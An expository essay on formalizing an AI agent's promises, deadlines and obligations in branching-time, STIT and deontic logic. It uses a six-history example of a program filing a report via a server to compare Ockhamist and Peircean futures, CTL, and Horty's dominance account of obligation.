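# Formalizing an AI agent's promises, commitments and deadlines in branching-time logic

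## What are branching time, "seeing to it that" and obligation operators?

Branching-time logic is a family of formal languages for reasoning about an open future. Its models are trees in which the past is a single trunk and the courses that events can still take are the branches. Logics of "seeing to it that", or STIT logics, add agents whose choices rule out some of the branches. Deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission, classifies some of those choices as permissible and others as not. By combining the three, one can try to express that an agent has promised something, that a duty now binds it, that a deadline has passed, and that the agent did or did not bring about the promised result.

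Philosophers developed most of these tools to study free will and human action. Computer scientists adopted them because programs also act among other agents whose behaviour they do not control. In *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, Lyon and van Berkel (2024) describe stit ("seeing to it that") as central to the study of agency in artificial intelligence. Suppose an AI agent, a program that acts on someone's behalf, tells its user that a report will be in by a certain time. The user would like to know what the program has bound itself to do, how long it can still comply, and who is at fault if no report arrives.

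### Moments and histories

The points of the tree are *moments*, each representing the state of the whole system at one instant. Moments are ordered as earlier and later. The tree can branch towards the future but not towards the past, so each moment has exactly one past and possibly several futures. Formally, if two different moments both come before a third, one of them comes before the other. A *history* is a maximal path through the tree, meaning that no further moment could be added to it, and it represents one complete course of events. Many histories can pass through the same moment and separate later.

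Arthur Prior, the founder of tense logic, treated time as a single line in *Time and Modality* (1957). On 3 September 1958 a very young Saul Kripke wrote to him and sketched a branching tree instead, and Prior developed the idea during the 1960s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025). Prior wanted to capture a kind of possibility that changes as time passes. If told that something could have happened, one should ask, "When could it have happened?" Müller (2014), in *Nuel Belnap on Indeterminism and Free Action*, adds that Richmond Thomason made the formal theory rigorous in 1970. The name "branching time" remained in use, although the philosopher Nuel Belnap, who did more than anyone to develop stit from this theory, rejected it because he held that histories branch and time does not.

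### A promised report

An example model has two agents, a program A and a server B. At moment m0 (time 0), A either promises to file a report or declines. After promising, at m1 (time 1), A either files at once or waits. After waiting, at m2 (time 2), A either tries to file or waits again, while B is either up or down. An attempt at m2 succeeds only if B is up. The deadline is time 3, and a report that arrives then is on time. The model therefore has six histories.

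| History | m0 (time 0) | m1 (time 1) | m2 (time 2) | Report in at time 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h0 | A declines | – | – | no |
| h1 | A promises | A files | – | yes, since time 2 |
| h2 | A promises | A waits | A tries, B up | yes |
| h3 | A promises | A waits | A tries, B down | no |
| h4 | A promises | A waits | A waits, B up | no |
| h5 | A promises | A waits | A waits, B down | no |

Let *filed* be the statement that the report has been filed. It becomes true at time 2 on h1 and at time 3 on h2, and stays true from then on. Let *promised* be the statement that A has made the promise. It is true from m1 onwards, and never on h0.

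Time 2 falls at m2 on four of the histories, at a different moment on h1 and at yet another on h0. Stit theorists call such a set of simultaneous moments an *instant*. Deadlines need instants because "by time 3" has to mean the same on every branch, but a tree doesn't by itself specify which moments are simultaneous, so instants are an added assumption. Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, whose book *Facing the Future* (2001) is the standard treatment of stit, were wary of instants because they resembled Newton's absolute time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes them as saying, "We use it, but we don't trust it." The assumption seems fairly harmless for a program that reads a system clock.

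The example also assumes that time advances in steps, whereas Belnap's theory allows time to be continuous. Müller observes that computer scientists usually give up this generality because stepwise time is much easier to work with. Stepwise time also makes it possible to define an operator X, meaning "at the next moment".

### Truth at a moment and on a history

At m1, whether the report will be in by time 3 depends on which history is followed. It will be in on h1 and h2, but not on h3, h4 or h5. Stit logic follows Thomason and evaluates every formula at a pair, written m/h, of a moment and a history that runs through it. Xφ is true at m/h when φ is true at the next moment on h. So XX *filed* ("two steps from now the report is in") is true at m1/h2 and false at m1/h3. Logicians disagree about whether a plain "I will file it", uttered at m1 with no history specified, is true or false.

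The formula □φ, "it is settled that φ", is true at m/h just when φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ through m. Its dual ◇φ, "φ is still possible", is true when φ holds on at least one history through m. At m1 it is settled that A has promised, because all five histories through m1 share that past, but it is not settled whether the report will be in by time 3. At time 3 on h3, it is settled that the report is not in.

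This kind of openness concerns the world, not what A knows, so the server's state at m2 is undecided in the model itself. If the server had already crashed at time 1 without A knowing, h2 and h4 would not pass through m2, and the tree would have a different shape. Anyone who models a real program has to decide which situation holds, because what an agent can bring about depends on it.

### Choices

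An agent can seldom choose one future and make it happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* (2009) observes that an agent can instead act to rule out certain futures. In Lyon and van Berkel's example, if I decide to go to a concert, my friends may come or stay at home, but the futures in which I stay at home are no longer possible.

For each agent and each moment, a stit model splits the histories through that moment into non-overlapping groups called *choice cells*, one for each choice open to the agent. By choosing, the agent confines the future to one cell, and chance or other agents determine which history in that cell occurs.

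| Moment | Choice cells of A | Choice cells of B |
|---|---|---|
| m0 | decline {h0}; promise {h1, h2, h3, h4, h5} | a single cell |
| m1 | file {h1}; wait {h2, h3, h4, h5} | a single cell |
| m2 | try {h2, h3}; wait {h4, h5} | up {h2, h4}; down {h3, h5} |

At m0 and m1 the server has only one cell, which contains every history through the moment. Stit theory permits such vacuous choices. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, suspected that most people have only vacuous choices most of the time, and certainly when asleep.

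The server can be called an agent that chooses because, in the basic formalism, an agent is just a label with a division of histories attached. Beliefs and intentions play no part. One could equally attribute the server's being up or down to nature, and this would not change A's own cells or anything one can derive about what A sees to.

Two conditions restrict these divisions. One is *no choice between undivided histories*, which Belnap credits to Philip Kremer and to Franz von Kutschera. Two histories are *undivided* at a moment if they share some later moment, and an agent's choices must put two such histories in the same cell. In the example, h1 and h2 both run from m0 to m1, so nothing A does at m0 can select h1 over h2. A can see to it at m0 that there is a promise, but h3, h4 and h5 remain as open as h1, and no choice available at m0 guarantees the report. A can plan to promise and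 then file at once, but that strategy spans two moments, and the basic stit operator covers a single choice at a single moment.

The other condition is the *independence of agents*. Pick any one cell for each agent at a moment, and at least one history must lie in all of them. Belnap's earlier name for it was "Something Happens". At m2 there are four combinations, and each contains exactly one history: try and up give h2, try and down give h3, and so on. As a formula, the condition for two agents is

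(◇[A]φ ∧ ◇[B]ψ) → ◇([A]φ ∧ [B]ψ),

where [A]φ means that A sees to it that φ. If A has a choice that secures φ, and B has one that secures ψ, then it is possible for both to make those choices together.

At m1 the cell "file" contains only h1. Independence requires each of B's cells to overlap "file", and B's cells may not overlap one another, so B can have only one cell at m1. Having only h1 in "file" therefore makes filing at m1 certain to work, but it also leaves the server no choice at that moment. Giving the server a choice there would require splitting h1 into two histories.

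The independence condition can also fail to fit the facts. If A's attempt at m2 would overload the server and bring it down, then "try and up" contains no history and independence fails, unless the modeller moves the crash to a later moment. The usual justification for independence is that agents who act simultaneously in different places cannot influence each other, but a tree of moments contains no places, so stit has to impose independence as a separate axiom. Müller cites the logician Marek Sergot as one critic of the condition who works in a related formalism without it.

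### Seeing to it

Belnap traces the logic of agency back to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making something be so or not be so. In the twentieth century, interest in the subject came mostly from law and ethics, where sentences of the form "X ought to see to it that ..." need an account of the part after "ought". Brian Chellas gave the first explicit semantics in 1969, in a study of imperatives. Von Kutschera had nearly all the ideas behind present-day stit by 1986, and Belnap and Perloff introduced their own version in 1988.

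The simplest operator is the *Chellas stit*. The formula [i]φ is true at m/h when φ is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in the choice cell of agent i that contains h. This means that i's choice on h guarantees φ, whatever everyone else does.

A files the report at m1 on h1. The cell that contains h1 is {h1}, and the report is in two steps later on h1. So [A]XX *filed* is true at m1/h1, which means that A sees to it that the report is in by time 3.

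The report also arrives in time on h2, but A never guarantees that it will. At m2, the cell containing h2 is "try", {h2, h3}. One step later the report is in on h2 but not on h3, so X *filed* is true at m2/h2 while [A]X *filed* is false. A did not guarantee it at m1 either, because the cell "wait" contains three histories on which the report never arrives.

The server, B, did not guarantee the filing either. B's cell at m2/h2 is {h2, h4}, and on h4 the server is up but A has sent nothing. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) includes an operator, [Agt]φ, which is true when the joint action of all agents ensures φ. A's choice of "try" and B's choice of "up" together leave only h2, so [Agt]X *filed* is true at m2/h2.

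Under Chellas stit, an agent sees to anything that is already settled, which sounds odd. At time 2 on h1, for example, it is settled that the report is in. Anything settled holds throughout every cell, so [B] *filed* is true there and the idle server "sees to it" that the report is in. The *deliberative stit* removes such cases by also requiring that φ not be settled, which gives [i]φ ∧ ¬□φ. Von Kutschera introduced this operator, and John Horty and Belnap developed it in a 1995 paper. Under it, B does not see to the report at time 2 on h1. A still sees to the report at m1/h1, because a report by time 3 was not yet settled at m1, and to the promise at m0, because there is no promise on h0. Each operator can be defined from the other using □, so the choice between them is largely one of convenience, though Chellas stit has the simpler logic.

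Belnap and Perloff began with a backward-looking operator, the *achievement stit*. It is true at a moment if some earlier choice by the agent guaranteed the present result at this instant, and the result was not guaranteed anyway. In the example, it gives the same verdicts, but evaluated after the action. At time 2 on h1, A has seen to it that the report is in, with the choice at m1 as witness. At time 3 on h2, A has not seen to it, because no choice of A's at m0, m1 or m2 was enough to guarantee the result.

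On h2, A waits at m1, and this choice guarantees that A is not seeing to the report at that moment. Stit theorists treat this as *refraining*, which means seeing to it that one does not see to something. Refraining is weaker than seeing to it that no report arrives, because A's waiting at m1 does not prevent the report, which still arrives on h2.

### Obligation

Deontic logicians had long written "it ought to be that φ" without specifying an agent. This form is inadequate for promises, because a promise binds the agent who made it. Belnap argued that the content of obligations, promises, orders and the like must always be that an agent sees to something, even where the grammar hides it. *In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff, 1993) takes its illustrations from Dumas's musketeers. When Queen Anne orders d'Artagnan to retrieve her diamonds, she sees to it that he has a new obligation,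 but she does not guarantee that he will retrieve them.

Horty's book *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) made the combination of stit and duty its own field of study. Its central operator, written here as O_i φ, means "agent i ought to see to it that φ". In *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, van Berkel and Lyon (2020) warn against confusing it with the weaker "it ought to be the case for agent i that φ", which need not be about i's choices. Informally, at each moment at least one of the agent's choices is permissible, and O_i φ is true when every permissible choice guarantees φ. Formal theories differ on whether a choice is permissible because of the value of its outcomes or simply because it is labelled permissible.

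One feature of the operator already matters for the example. Moral philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", and van Berkel and Lyon distinguish ten things this might mean. The version built into traditional deontic stit is

O_i φ → ◇[i]φ.

If agent i ought to see to it that φ, then i has a choice now that guarantees φ. It is not enough for φ to be possible. A lunar eclipse may be possible tonight, but no one has a duty to bring it about, because no one has a choice that guarantees it.

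Suppose A has promised and that at m1 A ought to see to it that the report is in by time 3. A can do this by filing at once, so the duty is consistent with the principle. But no other choice at m1 guarantees the report, so if every permissible choice must guarantee it, waiting at m1 is already forbidden. A therefore breaches the duty on h2 even though the report arrives on time. At m2 the deadline is still a full step away and the report may yet arrive, but neither trying nor waiting guarantees that it will, so O_A X *filed* is false there. At most A can have a duty to try. The user who accepted a promise of "by time 3" presumably did not mean that A had to file at time 1 or that the duty would lapse at time 2.

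## Is "I will do it" true when it is said, if the future is open?

At m1, just after promising, A tells its user "I will file it". Five histories run through m1, and the report arrives on only two of them. The sentence is therefore a *future contingent*, a statement about the future that is neither settled true nor settled false. Prior built two branching-time logics for such statements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic*, he took one to reflect the views of William of Ockham and the other those of Charles Sanders Peirce. The two logics use the same trees but give "will" different meanings.

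### Two clauses for "will"

Write Fφ for "it will be the case that φ".

| Reading | Fφ is true at m/h when |
|---|---|
| Ockhamist | φ is true at some later moment on h |
| Peircean | every history through m contains a later moment at which φ is true |

For predictions with a date, let F₂φ mean "in two steps, φ". For an Ockhamist, F₂φ is true at moment m on history h if φ holds two steps after m along h, so F₂ is equivalent to XX. A Peircean requires φ to hold two steps after m on every history through m.

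Since *filed* stays true once it has become true, "the report will be in by time 3", said at m1, is F₂ *filed*. For the Ockhamist it is true on h1 and h2 and false on h3, h4 and h5. For the Peircean, h3 alone makes it false at m1, with no need to specify a history, even if A is about to file. On h1 a Peircean can truly say from time 2 that the report will be in at time 3, because by then nothing can undo the filing, but on h2 a Peircean can never truly say so in advance. As Prior put it, on this reading it is not true that an event is going to happen until it is "beyond stopping".

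A Peircean F behaves exactly like an Ockhamist □F. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents*, Prior pointed out that one can treat the Peircean logic as the part of the Ockhamist logic in which F always has a □ directly in front of it. So an Ockhamist can express whatever a Peircean can, but not the other way round.

The Ockhamist and Peircean readings differ on *future excluded middle*, the principle F₂φ ∨ F₂¬φ. Iacona and Iaquinto (2023), in *Postsemantic Peirceanism*, quote Thomason's remark that "it will or it won't" has "the force of tautology". It does on the Ockhamist reading. At m1, F₂φ is true on h1 and h2 and F₂¬φ is true on the other three histories, so the disjunction is true on all five. On the Peircean reading, both disjuncts are false at m1, so the disjunction is false too. Peirceans do accept F₂φ ∨ ¬F₂φ, so they must distinguish "the report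 will not be in" (false at m1) from "it is not the case that the report will be in" (true at m1), though it is hard to hear any difference between the two in English.

*Retrogradation* is the principle that what is true now was going to be true. At time 3 on h2, the report is in, so the principle requires that it was true at m1, two steps earlier, that the report would be in two steps later. The Ockhamist agrees, because they evaluate the claim at m1 along h2. The Peircean disagrees, because h3 is still open at m1. On the Peircean view, the user would have to tell A that its "I will file it" had been false, even though the report was filed.

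The Peircean reading also treats "will" as "will inevitably". Someone who says that it will be sunny in London tomorrow means something stronger than "may" and weaker than "must", which Peirceans have no way to express.

Prior knew all this and still preferred the Peircean logic. He believed in free choice, and he could see nothing that would make a statement about a free agent's decision true before the agent had decided.

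Ockhamist and Peircean logic are each enough to block fatalism, but they reject different steps of the argument. *Branching Time, Fatalism, and Possibilities* (2024) describes Alice, a scholar who is about to submit an unfinished paper. She reasons that either the paper will be accepted or it won't. If it will, then necessarily it will, and if it won't, then acceptance is impossible, so she concludes that further work is pointless. An Ockhamist accepts her first premise but denies that "will" implies "necessarily will", while a Peircean accepts that implication but denies the first premise.

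Around 1380, the Oxford logician Richard Lavenham set out an old and rather good argument for the step from "will" to "necessarily". Suppose the report will be in at time 3. Then it was true at m0 that the report would be in three steps later. But m0 is past, and nobody can change the past, so that truth is settled, and so is the report's arrival. Ockham's reply was that "it was true at m0 that the report would be in" is about the past only in its grammar. At m1 the statement is true on h1 and h2 and false on h3 to h5, so it isn't settled. Philosophers now call such truths *soft facts* about the past. The Peircean reply is that it was not true at m0 that the report would be in.

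### Which history counts when someone speaks?

The Ockhamist clause makes "I will do it" true or false only relative to a history, and at m1 the speaker has no particular history to supply. Sandu, Proietti and Rivenc, in *Bivalence and future contingency*, consider this the major philosophical objection to Prior's Ockhamism. If all the histories through a moment are equally possible, it is unclear how anyone could single one out.

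Belnap rejected the question of whether a future contingent is true at m1 alone as incomplete, like asking whether "x is red" is true before anyone has said what x is. His position is consistent, but a user who wants to know whether A spoke the truth gets no answer.

Most philosophers who keep the Ockhamist clause therefore add a second definition. In *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, MacFarlane separates the *compositional semantics*, which gives the truth of a sentence at a moment and a history, from the *postsemantics*, which uses this to define the sentence's truth in the situation where someone says it. There are three main proposals for the postsemantics.

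Thomason's *supervaluation*, from 1970, counts a sentence as true at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment, false if it is false on every one, and neither otherwise. At m1, "I will file it" is neither true nor false. Future excluded middle and retrogradation remain valid, because both hold on each individual history. But an "or" sentence can now be true when neither half is, and truth at a moment is now the same as settled truth. The usual rule for turning an inference into a conditional also fails, since □φ follows from φ but "if φ then □φ" is not valid.

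MacFarlane's own *relativism* adds a second moment, when someone assesses the statement. A statement assessed after it is made is true if, at the moment of utterance, it is true on every history that passes through the moment of assessment. A's statement is neither true nor false when assessed at m1. It is still neither when assessed at m2, because h2 to h5 all pass through m2 and the statement is true on some of them and false on others. When assessed at time 3, it is true on h2 and false on h3. This method of assessment is close to what an auditor does with a log. It also accounts for the feeling that A's statement was open when A made it but, once the report was in, had been right all along.

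The third proposal is that one history is the one that will happen. Belnap and Mitchell Green, who opposed the idea, named it the *thin red line* in 1994. If the line runs along h2, then "I will file it" is true at m1 but not settled. Thomason objected that an indeterminist is not entitled to mark one branch as special. Defenders reply that there can be an actual future even though indeterminism rules out identifying it in advance. *The true futures* (Braüner 2023) traces this reply to a 1976 paper by McKim and Davis.

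A single line doesn't determine what will happen at moments off it, so thin-red-line theorists usually assign a line to every moment. Suppose the line from m1 runs along h2, and consider time 2 on h1, where A has filed the report. If we evaluate "the report was going to be in" there by stepping back to m1 and then forward along m1's line, we arrive at m2, where the report isn't in, so retrogradation fails. A simple repair is to evaluate the whole sentence along the line of the moment of speaking, using the Ockhamist clause. Braüner presents another semantics that keeps retrogradation, and proves that every formula valid in it is also valid in Ockhamist semantics, but not conversely. The extra Ockhamist validities equate statements that differ only in their predictions at moments off the true history.

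MacFarlane has a further objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with a forecast of sun in Berkeley. The same objection applies to the report example. If the line from m1 follows h3, A's statement at m1 is false. A user at time 3 on h2 must then agree that A spoke falsely, even though that user is holding the report.

### Can every open prediction be false?

A Peircean needs no privileged history, because the truth value at m1 is the same on every history. But if all future contingents are false, it is puzzling that people routinely assert them and nobody objects. This is the *assertion problem*. Scepticism about the future also follows, because only truths can be known, so nobody knows anything about matters that are still open. Supervaluationists face both problems, because they hold that future contingents are neither true nor false, and therefore not true.

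The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most logicians now regard the Peircean semantics as inadequate. Patrick Todd's book *The Open Future* (2021) is the main attempt to rescue the view. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Todd argues first that "will" quantifies over all available futures, and second that no brute facts about the future narrow these down, so every causally possible future is available. It follows that all future contingents are false. *Todd on the open future* (Wasserman 2025) replies that the first premise is unnecessary and the second unsupported.

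In *Précis of The Open Future*, Todd concedes to his critics that people assert future contingents and that, if his theory is true, those assertions are false. But he denies that this puts people under much pressure to stop making them. He also argues that nobody need retract a prediction that was borne out, because demanding a retraction would require proof that there had been no brute fact about the future, and a claim of speculative metaphysics can't be proved in that way. He draws a comparison with Trenton Merricks, who denies that chairs exist but doesn't correct people who count them.

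Probability is a harder problem for Todd, because it seems incoherent to hold that a sea battle tomorrow is likely and that "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is certainly false. He separates the world's tendency to produce the battle from the probability of the sentence. MacFarlane objects that "probably" and "will" would then no longer combine by the ordinary rules, and that nobody could work out the meaning of "it's likely that either it rained yesterday or it will rain tomorrow". Todd admits he has no solution. But he has a good objection to MacFarlane, who grants that asserting a future contingent breaks the rule to assert only truths, yet allows a speaker to be 90 per cent confident in one. It is odd to be that confident in something one already classes as untrue.

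Iacona and Iaquinto agree with the Peircean view that future contingents are false, but they give "will" the Ockhamist clause. They define a sentence as true at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment, and false otherwise. This makes "it will not" and "it is not the case that it will" equivalent again, and future excluded middle holds. They treat credibility separately from truth, as the total chance of the histories on which the sentence is true. If the agent files only on h1 and h2, whose chances at m1 are 0.5 and 0.2, then "I will file it" has credibility 0.7, although it is false. A drawback is that "it will" and "it won't" are both false while "it will or it won't" is true. Iacona and Iaquinto also acknowledge that their view shares supervaluationism's difficulties with assessing past predictions in retrospect.

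Supervaluationists, relativists, Iacona and Iaquinto, and thin-red-line theorists who adopt the simple repair all compute the truth of "will" along a single history. They disagree about what to call the result when it differs between histories. Someone writing a program specification can leave that question open, as long as the specification language includes the Ockhamist "will".

### What A promises and what A can guarantee

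The content of A's promise has to be Ockhamist. Suppose A had promised F₂ *filed* in the Peircean sense. That statement is false at m1 on all five histories, so the promise would have failed as soon as A made it, whatever A did next, and even filing at once would not have saved it. With the Ockhamist reading, what A promised comes true on h1 and h2 and fails on h3 to h5, which is how the user would sort them. (A promise may well commit the speaker to more than the truth of its content.)

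A guarantee such as "Whatever happens, the report will be in by time 3" is the Peircean claim □F₂ *filed*, which A cannot truthfully make at m1. The stit formula [A]F₂ *filed* means that A's present choice secures the report, which is weaker than the guarantee but stronger than a plain "I will do it".

| Formula at m1, with Ockhamist F | h1 | h2 | h3, h4, h5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F₂ *filed*: the report will be in | true | true | false |
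| [A]F₂ *filed*: A sees to it that it will be in | true | false | false |
| □F₂ *filed*: it will be in whatever happens | false | false | false |

In every stit model, □Fφ implies [A]Fφ, which implies Fφ, because A's choice cell on h contains h and is a subset of the histories through m.

If a Peircean "will" follows the stit operator instead, the logic can no longer express agency over the future. [A]□Fφ is true just when □Fφ is, because a formula that begins with □ has the same truth value on every history through the moment, whichever cell A chooses. A could then "see to" a future result only if it was already settled, and the deliberative stit, which excludes whatever is settled, would never be true of such a result. A logic in which agents bring things about therefore needs an Ockhamist "will" as its basic future operator, even if its designers also want to state guarantees.

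A cautious agent might say only "it is possible that I will file it", or ◇F₂ *filed*. This is true at m1 on all five histories, so it is settled. *Branching Time, Fatalism, and Possibilities* develops the point through Bob, a weaker scholar than Alice, who hopes only that his paper might be accepted. Whether or not acceptance is possible now, that fact is already settled. The argument is valid on the Ockhamist, Peircean and supervaluationist readings, and the article presents it as a new fatalist threat. The threat seems mild, since Bob's work today can still affect what is possible next month. But an agent that says only "I might" makes a claim that its present choice cannot falsify.

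### CTL and CTL*

The same distinction comes up when computer scientists check programs. A run of a program is a sequence of states, and the runs that can start from a given state form a tree. Computation Tree Logic, or CTL, describes such trees with two path quantifiers, A for "on all paths" and E for "on some path". (This A is not the agent A.) Temporal operators specify when something happens along a path, with F for "eventually", G for "always" and X for "next". *Decision Procedures and Expressiveness in the Temporal Logic of Branching Time* (Emerson and Halpern, 1985) describes CTL as an earlier branching-time logic with an "until" operator added.

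In CTL every temporal operator must have a path quantifier directly in front of it. For example, AF *filed* means "on all paths the report is eventually filed", and EF *filed* means "on some path it is". At m1 the first is false and the second true. AF is therefore the Peircean "will", except that computer scientists usually count the present as part of the future, while Prior's F covers only later moments. Writing AX AF *filed* removes this difference. A bare F *filed* is not a CTL formula, so A's plain "I will file it" has no translation into CTL.

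CTL* lifts the restriction, so F *filed* can stand alone. It is evaluated along one path, as an Ockhamist would do it, while A and E work like □ and ◇. Future excluded middle then returns. The CTL* formula A(XX *filed* ∨ XX ¬*filed*) is true at m1, whereas the nearest CTL formula, AX AX *filed* ∨ AX AX ¬*filed*, is false there. CTL also cannot express some useful conditions. For example, "If the server keeps coming back up, the report will be filed" is A(GF *up* → F *filed*), which has no CTL equivalent. CTL takes less computation, which is a large part of its appeal.

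If a CTL model checker shows that AF *filed* is false at m1, then A could fail to deliver. That doesn't mean A will fail, let alone that A has broken its word.

### Histories left out of the tree

Both the Peircean "will" and the Ockhamist □ quantify over every history, but logicians disagree about which histories to include. So far, every maximal path has counted. A *bundled tree* instead specifies a set of admissible histories, called the bundle. The only requirement is that each moment lie on at least one history in the bundle. The Ockhamist □ then ranges only over those histories.

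Suppose A promises to file the report, names no deadline, and can either file or wait at each step. For every step there is a history on which A files at that step, and there is also a history on which A waits forever. Each moment on that last history also lies on a history on which A files later, so a modeller can leave the endless wait out of the bundle and still cover every moment. If the modeller does so, "the report will inevitably be filed" and "at every step before filing, A can put it off once more" are both true. They cannot both be true in the full tree, because if the second is true there, the endless wait is one of the histories.

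Hirokazu Nishimura used a case of this form in 1979 to argue for restricted sets of histories. It seems consistent to believe that life on earth must have a last day and that on any day with life there could be life the day after. If time is discrete, these beliefs are consistent only if the history in which life never ends can be excluded. Belnap, Perloff and Xu replied that no property could justify counting only some maximal paths as real possibilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Johan van Benthem took the more practical view that people consider histories for particular purposes, so they may restrict the set to those that matter.

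For a program, the practical view seems right, provided the modeller has a reason for excluding the runs. A modeller can reasonably leave out runs on which a scheduler ignores a process forever if the scheduler is built not to do that. But if nothing in A's design prevents it from procrastinating forever, leaving out the run on which it does so just assumes that the report is inevitable.

The question cannot arise in the six-history example, because each history has a final moment of its own and so any bundle must contain all six. On the history where A waits forever, the undated promise "I will file it" was false from the start, but this never becomes settled, so the user can never say that A has broken the promise.

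## What makes an action obligatory at a given moment?

O_i φ is true when every choice permitted to agent i guarantees φ, so a theory of obligation must specify which choices are permitted. John Horty showed that it fails to do this by looking at the best possible futures and requiring the agent to do whatever it does in them, and most later deontic stit logics build on his alternative.

### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

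Suppose every history has a value, and let "it ought to be that φ" mean that φ is true on all the best histories through the present moment. Horty (2001), in *Agency and deontic logic*, used stit to refute the claim that "A ought to do it" means the same as "it ought to be that A does it". Deontic logicians had often assumed this claim, and stit allowed Horty to state it precisely.

What ought to be the case and what an agent ought to see to can differ when an outcome depends partly on luck. Ruhr University Bochum's *Session 10*, part of a logic course, gives the example of Albert, who is competing for a medal. If he does his best, he may win, which has value 8, or merely perform well, which has value 5. If he coasts, the value is 2. He wins on the best history, so it ought to be that he wins. But even on that history he doesn't see to it that he wins, because his choice leaves open that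 he merely performs well. Instead, it ought to be that he sees to it that he does his best. So far, placing a stit operator after "it ought to be that" gives sensible results.

In Horty's gambling case, what ought to be differs from what the agent ought to do. An agent can keep $5 or stake it, double or nothing, on a coin toss. Gambling leaves the agent with $10 or nothing, so the best history is the one on which it gambles and wins. On that history the agent sees to it that it gambles, since its choice guarantees that much, and so it ought to be that the agent sees to it that it gambles. Yet most of us, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Agency and Deontic Logic* remarks, would conclude that the agent has no obligation to gamble. The odds don't affect the argument, because the best history would still include a gamble even if the agent had one chance in a million of winning.

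### Comparing choices by dominance

*Agency and obligation* (Horty, 1996) takes its alternative from the theory of decisions under uncertainty. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) sets out that alternative for agents with finitely many choices.

Each history has one number as its value, the same for every agent. It might stand for total welfare or for success in a shared task, but not for one agent's private preferences. For agent i at a moment, a *state* is a combination of choices by all the other agents. One then compares i's choices state by state:

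- K′ *weakly dominates* K if, in every state, each history that K leaves open is worth no more than each history that K′ leaves open.
- K′ *strictly dominates* K if K′ weakly dominates K but K does not weakly dominate K′.
- A choice is *optimal* if no other choice strictly dominates it.
- O_i φ is true if every optimal choice guarantees φ.

In the gambling case, neither choice dominates the other, because gambling could leave the agent with $10 or nothing, while keeping the money leaves the agent with $5. Both choices are therefore optimal, so the agent has no duty to gamble or to refrain.

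At moment m2, A either tries to file the promised report or waits, and the server B is either up or down. Suppose a delivered report is worth 10. If A waits and the server is up, the user can still read last week's report, which is worth 4. If A tries and the server is down, the user gets an error message, which is worth 1.

| | B up | B down |
|---|---|---|
| A tries | h2: 10 | h3: 1 |
| A waits | h4: 4 | h5: 0 |

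Trying is better than waiting in both columns, so it strictly dominates waiting and is A's only optimal choice. A therefore ought to try. It also ought to be that the report arrives, because it does on h2, but O_A X *filed* is still false.

The duty to try holds at m2 on all four histories, including h4 and h5, where A violates it. Obligation differs from necessity in this respect, since □φ implies φ but O_A φ does not.

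Without the division into columns, we would have to compare h4 with h3, and trying would not dominate, because 4 is more than 1. Comparing within columns is called sure-thing reasoning, and it makes sense only if the agents' choices are independent. If A's attempt could bring the server down, it would be wrong to hold the server's state fixed while comparing A's options.

Now suppose that trying while the server is down corrupts the user's files, so that h3 is worth −2. Neither choice then dominates the other, so the duty to try disappears. A still has a *conditional* duty to try, given that the server is up. We evaluate this duty by ignoring the histories on which the condition fails and finding the optimal choices among the rest, which here means comparing 10 with 4. The conditional duty differs from "if the server is up, then A ought to try", which is false on h2 because the unconditional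 duty inside it still depends on both columns. *Deontic Reasoning with Incomplete Trust* (Bentzen 2011) generalizes Horty's account in a related direction, using rationalizable choices from game theory to model agents who trust one another.

A small change in values can remove a duty based on dominance. Suppose the histories have the values in the table and h1, where A files at m1, is also worth 10. The server has no real choice at m1, so there is only one state. None of the histories that waiting leaves open is worth more than 10, and some are worth less, so filing strictly dominates waiting. At m1, A therefore ought to see to it that the report is in by time 3. But if a report filed at m1 lacks the latest figures and is worth only 9, h2 is better than h1, both choices are optimal, and A has no duty to deliver. Making the failures in h3, h4 and h5 worse doesn't restore the duty, because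 h2 is still worth more than h1 and dominance doesn't depend on how likely h2 is. A user who had been promised the report would hardly accept that A's duty depended on whether h2 was worth more than h1.

### Marking choices as permitted

The alternative is to specify directly which choices are permitted. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (Van Berkel and Lyon, 2019) does without values and marks some of the histories through each moment as ideal for each agent. These must be the same whichever history through the moment one evaluates from. The histories in a choice cell must be either all ideal or all non-ideal, and each agent must have at least one ideal cell at every moment, so the modeller in effect labels whole choices as permitted. O_i φ is true if φ holds on all of i's ideal histories.

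Van Berkel and Lyon prove that this *neutral* logic has the same valid formulas as a version of Horty's dominance logic with time operators. The difficult part of the proof is finding values for a labelled model that make the labelled choices optimal. At a single moment, it is enough to give value 1 to the histories on which every agent keeps to its ideal choices, and 0 to the others. If "try" is A's ideal choice at m2 and "up" is B's, then h2 gets 1 and the rest get 0, and A again ought to try under the dominance definition.

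The two approaches have the same laws of obligation but differ in where the permissions come from. Labels seem to suit promises better. A modeller can label filing as the only permitted choice at m1 because A promised, even if a later report would be slightly better. But labels don't explain why a choice is permitted, so the modeller has to supply the reason.

In that proof, each value is assigned to a moment and a history together, so a history's value can change over time. Other deontic stit logicians gave each complete history a fixed value, often just 1 or 0, and van Berkel and Lyon object to doing so when the logic includes time. If all the histories through a moment have the same value, every choice is optimal, so an agent ought to see to something only if it is already settled, and nobody can violate such a duty. The histories through any later moment are a subset of those through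 the present one, so with fixed values they also all have the same value, and no duty that can be violated ever arises again.

Using only the values 0 and 1 for histories rules out many *contrary-to-duty* obligations, which arise when an agent has violated an earlier obligation. Suppose a report is late and agent A can either warn the user or stay silent. A ought to warn the user. If every history with a late report has value 0, warning is no better than silence, so A has no duty to warn. If a late report with a warning has value 1, it counts as being as good as a punctual report. Using three values avoids the problem, for example 10 for a punctual report, 3 for a late report with a warning and 0 for a late report without one.

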